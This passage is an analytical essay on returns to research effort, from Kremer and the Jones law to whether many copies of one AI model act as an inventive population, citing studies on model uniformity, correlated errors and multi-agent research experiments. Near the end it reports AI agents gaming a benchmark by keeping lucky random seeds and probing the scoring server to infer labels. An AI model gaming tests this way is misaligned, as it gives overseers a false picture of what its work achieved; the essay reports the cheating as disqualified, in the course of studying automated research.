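Economists usually ignore who talks to whom and ask how total research output depends on the number of researchers. In the broadest version of the question, everybody counts as a possible inventor. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are. Since any number of people can use the same invention, a population twice as large would then improve its technology twice as fast.

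### A million years of population growth

Kremer's other main assumption, which goes back to Thomas Malthus, is that for most of history better technology led to more people, not richer ones. Together, the two assumptions imply that a population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. A population growing at 0.1% a year would grow at 0.2% once it had doubled.

Estimates of world population roughly fit this pattern until recently. There were perhaps 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 545 million in 1600. Growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600, and it reached 2% in the 1960s. In 1960, three engineers extended a similar curve and concluded, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has been slowing since the 1960s. Kremer argues that growth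 slowed because technology eventually improved faster than population could grow, so incomes rose and richer families had fewer children.

The pattern alone doesn't show that population drove technology. Technology might have accelerated because each invention made the next one easier. Kremer calculated that this explanation requires very strong feedback. If it were right, technology's growth rate should have risen about eightfold when technology doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but it didn't.

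His comparison of separate landmasses deals better with reverse causation, because better technology doesn't make a landmass larger. Rising seas cut the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from the Old World and from one another around 10,000 BC. If all four began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have advanced faster technologically.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Kremer's model |
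|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

According to Kremer, four regions ranked in the same order by technology in 1500 as by land area. If size made no difference, the chance of this order would be one in 24. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, died out about 4,000 years after the seas rose.

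The comparison covers only four regions, and they differ in more than size. Larger continents also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Tasmania's place at the bottom depends partly on the claim that Tasmanians lost tools, which Collard and colleagues dispute. The model also underestimates population density in the Americas by a factor of more than six. Kremer suggests several possible reasons, including errors in the figure for 10,000 BC and differences in land quality.

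The population figures are another weakness. Many of the early ones are little more than guesses, and Kremer's main source often bases a region's population on its compilers' beliefs about the region's economy. Kremer replied that these beliefs biased the figures against his theory, since the compilers expected population to rise after a major invention and then level off. His reply is reasonable about the direction of the bias, but the figures are still too inaccurate to measure an exponent.

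Kremer's claim is stronger than the claim that growth sped up. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* defines the "Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis" as the idea that the economy's growth rate rose in proportion to its size from the beginnings of farming until the 20th century. Growth could have accelerated over that period without following this rule.

### The Jones law of motion

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a more flexible equation for research:

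growth rate of A = θ A^(−β) E^λ

Here A is the level of technology, or the efficiency of some process, and E is research effort. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research, and its value depends on the units used for A and E.

The difficulty exponent β determines how quickly progress gets harder as A rises. If β = 0, the same effort produces the same percentage growth forever. If β = 1, doubling A halves the growth rate from a given effort, so constant effort adds the same absolute amount each year. If β = 3, a 10% increase in A lowers that growth rate by about a quarter.

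The parallelization exponent λ determines how much faster progress becomes when more people work at the same time. A thousand times as many researchers make progress about 16 times as fast if λ = 0.4, and about 126 times as fast if λ = 0.7.

Kremer's basic model sets λ = 1 and β = 0 and counts the whole population as E. When he let both exponents vary and combined ancient population growth with modern productivity growth, he got a λ of about 1.2 and a β of about 0.6. A λ above 1 is possible if people in larger populations have more contact and can specialize more.

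A single λ is unlikely to hold at every scale. If λ were 0.4 throughout, a thousand average researchers would achieve only as much as one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which seems too pessimistic. But the same λ implies that going from 100 to 1,000 researchers makes research 2.5 times as fast, which is believable in a crowded field.

Duplicated work could produce this change. Suppose a field has 1,000 promising experiments, and each researcher picks one at random without knowing the others' choices. A hundred researchers cover about 95 experiments, 1,000 cover about 632, and 10,000 cover nearly all of them. λ is about 0.8 between 100 and 1,000 researchers, but only about 0.2 between 1,000 and 10,000.

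### Which causes apply to AI copies

Duplicated work, which economists call "stepping on toes", is one reason for λ to be below 1. Another is that the best researchers usually enter a field early, so a field that expands has to hire weaker ones. This second reason doesn't apply to copies of an AI model, because the thousandth copy is as capable as the first. Estimates of λ that simply count human researchers may therefore be too low for AI.

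AI researchers can also duplicate each other's work, and the problem may be worse among copies that tend to choose the same experiments. But some human duplication comes from rival firms racing to patent the same invention, and a single company can tell its agents not to race. If a laboratory adds agents but no computers for experiments, each agent can test less, so an estimate of λ can reflect a shortage of equipment as well as duplication.

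How quickly the workforce grows may also matter. In their 2017 working paper on research productivity, Bloom, Jones and colleagues assume for simplicity that λ = 1. They note that duplication might be a serious problem if a country doubled its research within a year, but less so if research grew gradually. Human research has mostly grown gradually, while a company can start a thousand more AI agents in an afternoon.

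### Falling research productivity

The published version of that paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), is the main source for the claim that β is above zero. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the research effort put into it. This ratio should stay constant if λ = 1 and β = 0, but they found that it falls almost everywhere they looked.

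Their best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a growth rate of about 35% a year. To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the wages of highly educated workers. The result is an "effective number of researchers", in which less able people count for less because they earn less. Between 1971 and 2014, effort rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

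The fall in semiconductor research productivity depends on which spending is counted. It is 8-fold under a narrow definition of semiconductor research and 26-fold under a broad one. Intel's figures give a 347-fold decline, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects one firm's expansion. Research productivity for crop yields also fell, by about 5% a year. For the American economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, while research effort has risen 23-fold.

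Falling research productivity shows that β is positive, provided that effort drives progress at all, but the returns to research, r, can still be high or low. Research productivity in chips fell 18-fold, yet the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over the same 43 years. Dividing the growth rate of output (35%) by that of effort (6.8%) gives an r of about 5. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reports that American productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research effort grew by 5.15%, so the same division gives an r of only about 0.27 for the whole economy.

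The estimate of r also depends heavily on the measure of effort. Kremer's exponents imply an r of 2 for the whole economy, because he measured effort by the entire population, which grew much more slowly than the number of researchers.

### The dispute over harder ideas

Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of "harder". Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives the example of American corn. From 1980 to 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. This was 1.5% of the yield in 1980 but only about 1% in 2008. Bloom and colleagues would call this a decline in research productivity, while their critics would say researchers were as productive as ever. Both descriptions correspond to a β of about 1 in the Jones law.

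Other critics object to the choice of technologies. Clancy cites Guzey and Rischel, who argue that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology, as when cars replaced horses, so each technology might become harder to improve even if progress as a whole didn't. Bloom and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They also looked at the whole economy and at medicine, where new kinds of treatment keep arriving, and found the same decline in both.

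Growth theorists have a more formal version of the objection. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, by the economist Trammell, explains models in which a larger population develops more products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. In these models, adding researchers doesn't speed up growth, even if no individual product gets harder to improve. Evidence that existing products do get harder to improve doesn't settle whether the models are right, because entrepreneurs may keep replacing those products with new ones that are easier to improve. Trammell's best guess is that rising difficulty explains most, but not all, of the long fall in research productivity.

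*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) questions whether ideas are scarce. It links patents to records of American firms from 1977 to 2021, which makes it possible to study how research produces ideas separately from how ideas produce growth. Patents per dollar of research spending fell among publicly traded firms, whose share of patents was shrinking, but rose for firms as a whole. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken. Instead, factors common to all firms reduced growth after the early 2000s.

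Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and their result is compatible with a positive β. A firm that adds 100 patents a year increases a stock of 1,000 by 10% but a stock of 10,000 by only 1%, so its stock of ideas grows more slowly even though it finds as many new ideas each year. Fort and colleagues similarly note that their estimates predict more patents from more research, but not necessarily a higher growth rate of patents.

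Their study also contains something close to an estimate of λ. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1% more on research tended to get 0.26% more patents, and by the 2010s, the figure was 0.48%. At these rates, a firm that spent twice as much on research would get 20% to 39% more patents. The figures aren't causal estimates, and they omit any benefit to other firms, but they suggest strongly diminishing returns within a firm.

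Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* infers from this research that even millions of AI geniuses might not produce a productivity boom, because new ideas also have to spread through the economy. This is a good reason for caution about economic growth, but it matters less for AI research, because a laboratory can use a better training method as soon as it has tested it.

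### Returns to research in software

Software is a closer comparison for AI research than corn or the whole economy. Erdil and his co-authors, then at the research organization Epoch AI, estimated the returns to research in five areas of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved for more than a decade. They measured A by how much less computation newer versions needed to play as well as older ones, and E by the number of tests contributors ran each day.

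| Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | 0.68 to 0.98 (one standard error) |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 (90%) |
| Logic solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 (90%) |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 (90%) |

In the simplest models, automated research on a fixed stock of hardware accelerates only if r is greater than 1. The central estimate is below 1 for chess and above 1 in the other four areas. But each of those four estimates relies on a single average rate of progress, and measures effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives more weight to the chess estimate.

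The chess data gave a separate estimate of λ, about 0.39, which is close to the 0.4 in the earlier example. But this estimate measures the return to running more tests, not to having more programmers, so it is weak evidence about a laboratory that adds AI researchers without adding computers for experiments.

The chess data also show that dividing one growth rate by another can give a misleading estimate of r. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests grew by 23%, which gives an r of 2.4, but the full statistical model gives about a third of that. Simple division works well only when both rates have been steady for a long time or λ is large.

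### Why data fix the ratio better than λ

When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the growing difficulty of progress exactly cancels the effect of more effort:

β × growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of E

Rearranging gives r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of E. Any λ and β with this ratio fit a history of steady growth perfectly, so a century of such growth can determine r without constraining λ.

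The difference shows only when effort changes suddenly. Suppose effort and efficiency have both been growing at 5% a year, so r = 1. Effort then jumps a thousandfold and keeps growing at 5% a year. The table compares two pairs of exponents that fit the past equally well.

| | λ = β = 0.4 | λ = β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress just after the jump | 16 times as fast | 251 times as fast |
| Efficiency after 1 year, compared with no jump | 1.9 times | 20 times |
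| Efficiency after 10 years, compared with no jump | 26 times | 252 times |
| Efficiency eventually, compared with no jump | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |

The ratio r determines how far the extra researchers eventually raise efficiency, while λ determines how large the initial burst is. Forecasts for the first year after a company deploys a huge number of AI researchers depend heavily on λ, the exponent that is hardest to estimate from historical data.

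Real growth is never perfectly steady, so the data contain some information about λ, but often very little. In the American data that Bloom and colleagues used, effort and productivity rise together with a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data equivalent to about three observations for estimating the exponents separately. Their best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. They could not reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on productivity. But if λ is positive, r is about 0.25, with a standard error of only 0.06.

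That result is a problem for the argument that ideas have become harder to find, which assumes that researchers drive growth. But it isn't evidence that they don't. There are good independent reasons to think research causes progress, and three observations could hardly confirm that link.

Chess gives a clearer answer because the number of tests rose and fell while efficiency kept improving. But contributors may have run more tests when they had promising ideas, which would distort the estimate of λ. A cleaner measurement would need changes in effort that are unrelated to how promising the research looks. Erdil and colleagues looked for a source of such changes but did not find a suitable one.

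### Large cities and large fields

Evidence from cities seems to show that λ is above 1. Bettencourt and colleagues (2007) found that, across American metropolitan areas, new patents are proportional to population raised to the power of about 1.27. A city ten times as large would have about 19 times as many new patents, or nearly twice as many per person.

This exponent relates patents to total population rather than to the number of researchers. In the same data, the number of inventors rises with population to the power of about 1.25, so a city with ten times the people has about 18 times the inventors. Patents are therefore almost proportional to inventors. Larger cities have a higher share of inventors, perhaps because inventors move there. An inventor who moves from Cleveland to Boston adds to Boston's patent total without necessarily adding to the country's. Proportional returns would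 still be far better than a λ of 0.4, but the inventor count includes only people who obtained patents, so it leaves out researchers who found nothing.

Later critics also questioned the shape of the curve. In 2011, the statistician Cosma Shalizi reanalysed economic output and personal income in American cities and found that he could not tell from the data whether they followed a power law or another curve, such as a logarithmic one. City totals rise with population under almost any theory, which makes a power law appear to fit better than it does. He did not reanalyse patents, but the same problem could affect them.

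Studies of scientific fields suggest the opposite. Chu and Evans (2021) found that as a field grows, the list of its most-cited papers changes more slowly. Clancy includes this result among several signs that science is slowing. Chu and Evans argue that when too many papers appear, researchers can't read them all and rely on work that is already well known. Fay and colleagues suspected a similar overload, on a much smaller scale, in their paper-plane experiment.

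The two findings are compatible because they use different measures. Patent counts include every invention that qualifies, however minor, whereas a list of leading papers changes only when a newer paper displaces one of them. A field could therefore grow from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year while the number of its 50 leading papers replaced each year fell from 10 to 5.

A city's inventors also work on many different problems. A larger city can add a medical-device industry to its software industry, while newcomers to a single scientific field compete for the same readers and often for the same discoveries. Ten thousand AI agents might therefore resemble a large city if they are spread across hundreds of problems, or a crowded field if they all work on one training method.

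Slow turnover in the papers a field cites shows that attention becomes scarcer as output grows. It doesn't prove that progress is slow, because those papers may still be the best foundation.

### Do logarithmic returns fit history?

If returns are logarithmic, as in Henrich's model of skill, ln E replaces E^λ in the Jones law. When effort grows by a constant percentage each year, ln E rises by only a constant amount. If β is above zero, the growing difficulty of progress eventually outweighs this rise, and growth slows towards zero.

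Moore's law did not slow down much between 1971 and 2014, although research effort grew roughly exponentially. Whether this counts against logarithmic returns depends on the size of β. If the industry began with 1,000 effective researchers and ended with 18,000, logarithmic returns with β = 1 would have reduced growth from 35% a year to less than 3%, which clearly didn't happen. With β = 0.023, growth would have stayed within about 2% of its original rate throughout. If effort kept growing as before, the growth rate would then take more than 350 years to halve.

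Four very different assumptions about returns can therefore fit the history of chips, each with its own value of β. The last column shows how much faster progress would become if the number of researchers suddenly rose from 18,000 to 18 million.

| Returns to effort | β that fits Moore's law | Increase in pace from a thousand times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional (λ = 1) | 0.19 | 1,000-fold |
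| Power law, λ = 0.7 | 0.14 | 126-fold |
| Power law, λ = 0.4 | 0.08 | 16-fold |
| Logarithmic | 0.023 | 1.7-fold |

The industry's record rules out logarithmic returns combined with a rapid increase in difficulty, but it can't choose between the rows of this table.

Kremer's much longer history is harder to reconcile with logarithmic returns. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, world population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. In his model, the growth rate of technology must have risen by a similar factor. The logarithm of population rose only 1.4-fold, so logarithmic returns would explain almost none of this acceleration, even with β = 0. But writing, trade and science also made each person more likely to invent something useful or to learn of other people's inventions. We can't separate these changes from the effect of population size using Kremer's data.

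Returns to more researchers might also be logarithmic, or worse, on any one problem but better for society as a whole, because a growing population takes up new problems. Trammell describes a 1998 model by Alwyn Young in which progress on a given product depends roughly on the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would speed up that progress by only about 36%. In this model, a larger workforce helps mainly by developing more products.

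The long-run record does not show what happens when a very large workforce joins one problem all at once. The semiconductor industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold, and many of the problems its researchers faced in 2014 did not exist in 1971. A company that increases its number of agents a thousandfold overnight can only give them problems it already knows about.

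## Whether copies of one model count as a population

A company that starts a thousand agents has a thousand more workers, but they may not count as a thousand inventors in Henrich's sense, because a collective brain gains from a new member who knows or tries something the others don't. Premise 4 therefore depends on how much each copy of a model contributes that the other copies don't.

| Feature | Human population | Instances of one model |
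|---|---|---|
| Variation between members | Different genes, upbringing and training | Same trained network; chance, instructions and notes make the difference |
| Copying accuracy | Learners lose skill and make mistakes | Exact |
| Training time | Decades for each person | None for each extra copy |
| Memory | Separate, and mostly lost at death | Separate or shared, and permanent if saved |
| Shared results | Slow, through teaching, talk and papers | Fast, though reading takes computing time |
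| Fresh information | Daily life, accidents and outside events | Experiments, searches and whatever people supply |

AI models mostly have the advantage in copying accuracy, training time, memory and sharing. The doubts are about variation and fresh information. Much human variation comes from growing up in different places. Henrich told Patel that people are nine times as likely to patent in a narrow field if their parent of the same sex held a patent in it. People from Silicon Valley tend to patent in computing and people from Boston in biotechnology, even after both have moved to New York. Copies of a model have no such differences in upbringing.

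### Henrich's reply to Patel

When Patel described AIs that could copy and share everything they knew, Henrich saw "great potential for expanding the collective brain". He said he had no strong opinions on the details, but several things worried him. He said many innovations began when somebody copied something incorrectly and got a better result, and exact copying removes such mistakes. He also said chance meetings matter, and pointed to a study that tracked phones in Silicon Valley and found that companies cited each other's patents more often when their employees went to the same coffee shops.

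Henrich also worried that a population of AIs might be too uniform and face too few shocks. In human societies, economic crises, bad weather, wars and pandemics keep bringing in new information. Patel replied that AIs could explore a wider range of cultures than people and copy the successful ones exactly. Henrich found this interesting as a broad sketch, but warned that an exact copy of a successful organization might not work a decade later, when everything around it had changed. He thought "lots of different variants" could fix this.

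The loss of copying errors is the easiest to make up for, because a program can change a method at random and discard the changes that fail. A program can also pair agents at random, but this is useful only if the two agents know different things. Shocks are harder to replace, because a shock such as a pandemic raises questions that nobody was asking. An experiment can surprise the agent that runs it, but it usually addresses an existing question.

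### What duplication costs

As in the earlier example of duplicated experiments, 1,000 researchers who each pick one of 1,000 equally likely ideas find about 632 of them. Now suppose that about 500 of the researchers pick from the same ten favourites and the rest pick at random from the other 990. The group finds all ten favourites but only about 393 of the others, or 403 ideas in total.

One way to express this loss is an effective number of researchers, meaning how many people choosing evenly and independently would find as many different ideas. If there are M possible ideas and a group finds D of them,

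effective number = ln(1 − D/M) / ln(1 − 1/M)

| Researchers | Ideas found, even choice | Ideas found, half on favourites | Effective number with favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 59 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 403 | 515 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 994 | 5,060 |

Going from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 adds 368 ideas if they choose evenly and 591 if half of them choose favourites. The second group gains more only because its first 1,000 researchers left more ideas untouched. With 100 or more researchers, such a group has an effective number roughly 50% to 60% of its actual size, so a company could make up for the favourites by running about twice as many agents.

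A shared blind spot is worse. If copies of a model can think of only 200 of the 1,000 ideas, a million copies will still find only 200, and their effective number will never exceed 223.

One early result is only weak evidence of such a ceiling. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), an AI agent generated 4,000 research ideas on each topic, and only 200 of them were not duplicates. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier idea was above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical, so the last idea was compared with 3,999 others. If 0.5% of comparisons between different ideas exceeded 0.8 by chance, independently of one another, the method would find about 200 unique ideas even if all 4,000 were different.

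### How alike the answers are

The best-known study of uniformity, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), put 100 open-ended everyday requests to more than 70 language models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. It measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One model's 50 answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random from the whole collection. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of them compared it to a river.

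Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary. They instead used pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some uniformity remains, but less than the first comparison suggested. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be, and people may also repeat familiar metaphors, such as time as a river, which dates from antiquity.

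Schaeffer and his colleagues found a river in 80.5% of their own sample of 750 metaphors from 15 newer models. The rest contained many rarer images. The models therefore seem to strongly prefer rivers rather than be unable to produce alternatives, although most of the rare images came from answers that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares human and model research ideas, which bear more directly on the question. The researchers identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. One of the nine then sorted all the ideas, human and artificial, into seven kinds of motivation. Connecting separate lines of work motivated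 12% of the human ideas, but 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. By a standard measure of variety, the human ideas were as varied as if they were spread evenly over six kinds of motivation, and each model's as if they were spread evenly over about three or four.

The models' instructions to look for gaps across the papers may explain part of this difference, because they invite proposals to connect the papers. Seven broad categories also can't show how many different ideas each contains. Still, the study makes roughly the right comparison for premise 4, between the work of thousands of human teams and thousands of answers from a single model.

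### Shared mistakes

Researchers who think alike are also likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably exceed 33% too. It is more worrying that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

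Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what such similarity costs when models vote. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If k models vote and their errors have an average correlation of φ, they are worth

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as only about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even a million models would count as fewer than 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, hardly better than its best member, while independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

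Groups of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes by the same formula, depending on the questions. However, this comparison favours people, because the human majority's answer was counted as correct. Forecasting is a fairer test, since events decide who was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier studies of human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, any number of forecasters is worth at most 1.3 independent ones.

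These studies compare different models, but copies of one model also share errors that averaging can't remove. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates two kinds of error in rough numerical estimates. The random part was independent between copies, so averaging their answers reduces it. The other part is the model's typical error on a given question, which every copy shares. These typical errors were correlated even between different models, at about 0.65 by the more reliable measures.

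Effective votes and effective researchers are different measures, because a search can succeed where a majority vote fails. A search needs only one member to find the answer, as long as the group can recognize it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but on a question with four options, 15 random guessers would include a correct answer 98.7% of the time. Without a reliable test, a laboratory can't tell a discovery from a lucky guess, and asking more copies of the same model for their opinion will help little.

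### Identical agents and mixed ones

The clearest comparison of the effects of agents' number and variety is in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, ICLR 2026). The study used three small models from different developers and seven sets of questions covering arithmetic, logic, common sense and medicine. Teams of 2 to 16 agents either voted on an answer or debated it for four rounds. Some teams had identical agents, while others had agents that differed in underlying model, persona (an instruction such as "you are a careful logician"), or both. The table gives the results for voting.

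| Team | Agents needed to match 16 identical ones | Best accuracy at any size |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 16 | 65.5% |
| Different personas | 8 | 66.0% |
| Different models | 4 | 71.5% |
| Both | 2 | 76.9% |

Two agents that differed in both respects did slightly better than 16 identical ones. Debate produced much the same pattern. Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, and mixed teams at about eight.

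The results for identical teams are averages over the three models, so mixed teams may have done better partly because they included the strongest model. A laboratory would compare a mixed team with copies of its best model, and in Kohli's study the mixed panel had almost no advantage in that comparison. The models were also small by current standards, and every question had a known answer. The diminishing returns are more convincing because they appeared for all three models, and Kohli's formula predicts them for any group whose members make similar errors.

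The evidence on whether variety improves actual research is mixed. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) found that agents with more varied ideas did better on a benchmark of machine-learning tasks. But *FML-bench* (2026), which tested six agents on 18 research tasks, found no significant association between the variety of an agent's solutions and its final result. A simple agent that kept making small improvements to its best solution nearly matched the best agent. This simple approach did well on tasks where improvements were plentiful, while broader searches did well where improvements were rare. If this pattern holds generally, uniform copies would be adequate for routine optimization but a poor choice for problems where the obvious approaches have failed.

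### Whether a laboratory can create variety

The easiest way to make a model's ideas more varied is to change its instructions. Schaeffer and his co-authors told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Of the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), personas and practical constraints made product ideas more varied, but an agent's ideas became much more alike when it repeatedly revised them to make them bolder. People working without AI still had the most varied ideas.

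Roles made a larger difference in research proposals. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had small groups of agents discuss a topic and write a proposal together, mostly using a single model. They ran each type of group 50 times on each of 20 topics. When the agents played junior researchers without a leader, the 50 proposals were as varied as about eight entirely different ones, compared with fewer than five when they played experts from different fields. The experts' proposals scored somewhat higher for quality, at 8.5 out of 10 compared with 7.9, although an AI model did the scoring.

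Adding agents to a discussion had a much smaller effect. Going from three agents to seven raised the effective number of proposals from about 3.1 to 3.3. The study reports this per agent, as a fall from 1.03 to 0.47, which makes larger groups look worse than they are because each discussion produces one proposal regardless of group size. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) also found that larger groups and more varied personas produced more varied ideas.

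Using different models only partly solves the problem. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the panel's effective votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9, partly because the best models failed on the same hard questions. Kohli lists specialist fine-tuning (training copies further on different material) as an open question. Outside information looks more promising. In *Nova* (2024), agents that planned searches for outside knowledge before each new round of ideas produced 3.4 times as many unique novel ideas as agents without this step.

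A laboratory can also avoid much duplication without making its agents more different. One instance can list 1,000 ideas, and the laboratory can assign a different one to each agent. Human science has no office that can assign work in this way. Asking for lists may also produce rarer ideas, since 26 of the 37 images for time in Schaeffer's sample appeared only in answers that offered several images. Assigning ideas removes the loss that comes from agents choosing the same favourites, but it can't add ideas that the model is unable to think of.

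### A thousand copies after a month apart

Separate histories alone might create variety. If a thousand identical instances worked apart for a month, each with its own memory, they would soon begin to differ, because language models usually generate text partly at random and experiments don't always turn out the same way.

Suppose each instance chooses between two options every day, and their shared habits lead them to the same one 90% of the time. After 30 days, the thousand instances have about 789 different histories, as a real population might, but any two of them have made the same choice on about 82% of days, compared with 50% if they had no habits in common.

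How much this overlap matters depends on whether each choice changes the ones that follow. If every choice opens its own line of work, two instances separate permanently the first time they choose differently, and only about 0.3% of pairs will still be on the same line of work after 30 days. But if every instance interprets results in the same way, instances that chose differently may return to the same approach, and 789 histories could contain only a few ideas.

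Chen, Tong and their colleagues ran 50 separate discussions on each topic, and even their most varied groups produced the equivalent of about eight different proposals, which points towards the second outcome. However, those agents only talked, so they had no experimental results to push them in different directions. Wen and colleagues' nine agents did run experiments, but they shared a forum, so they were not isolated.

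After a month of real experiments, the instances would probably count as a population in what they know, but much less so in how they judge results. One might have learned that a training method fails on larger models, and another that a widely used dataset contains errors. Each could then tell the others something new, which a collective brain requires. But if notes are their only memory, every instance still interprets those notes with the same network. If one instance tends to mistake a certain kind of lucky result for a discovery, most of the thousand will too, and their agreement will be little better evidence than a single opinion.

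Training each instance on its own month of work might also change its judgement, much as growing up in Boston or Silicon Valley affects what people invent. A laboratory could test this by asking the thousand experienced instances and a thousand fresh copies what to try next, then counting the different ideas in each set. If the experienced instances produced no more different ideas than the fresh ones, the month apart would have given them different memories without making them a more inventive population.

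## What experiments with many AI agents have found

Estimating λ for AI researchers requires running the same research with different numbers of agents. The best-known demonstrations didn't do this, so they show that a group of agents can make progress on a research problem, but not how much of that progress depended on the size of the group. Since June 2026, several experiments have varied the number of agents, nearly all on engineering tasks that a program can score.

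### Nine agents and two people

The nine agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment worked on weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels examples, and a stronger model has to learn the task from those labels without learning the weak model's mistakes. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or $22 per agent-hour.

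The agents could submit unlimited attempts to the server that held the test, so part of their score may come from repeated tries at the same questions. Some also cheated by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score best, or by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to work out the correct labels. The researchers disqualified the cases of cheating they found.

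The results carried over only partly to other problems. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect their simple set-up was partly responsible.

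The most useful comparison kept the number of agents at nine. In one run, each agent started with a different and deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. In the other, the agents got no directions and soon converged on a few approaches. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the undirected group reached almost three times the human score, which works out to a little under 0.7. Giving the agents different directions therefore improved the result a lot without adding more agents. More detailed guidance backfired. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many of them clustered around the same approach, and many others failed in practice after agents had committed to them.

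Wen and colleagues plot progress against total agent-hours. Nine agents working for about 89 hours each and one agent working for 33 days would both use about 800 agent-hours, but they ran only the nine-agent version.

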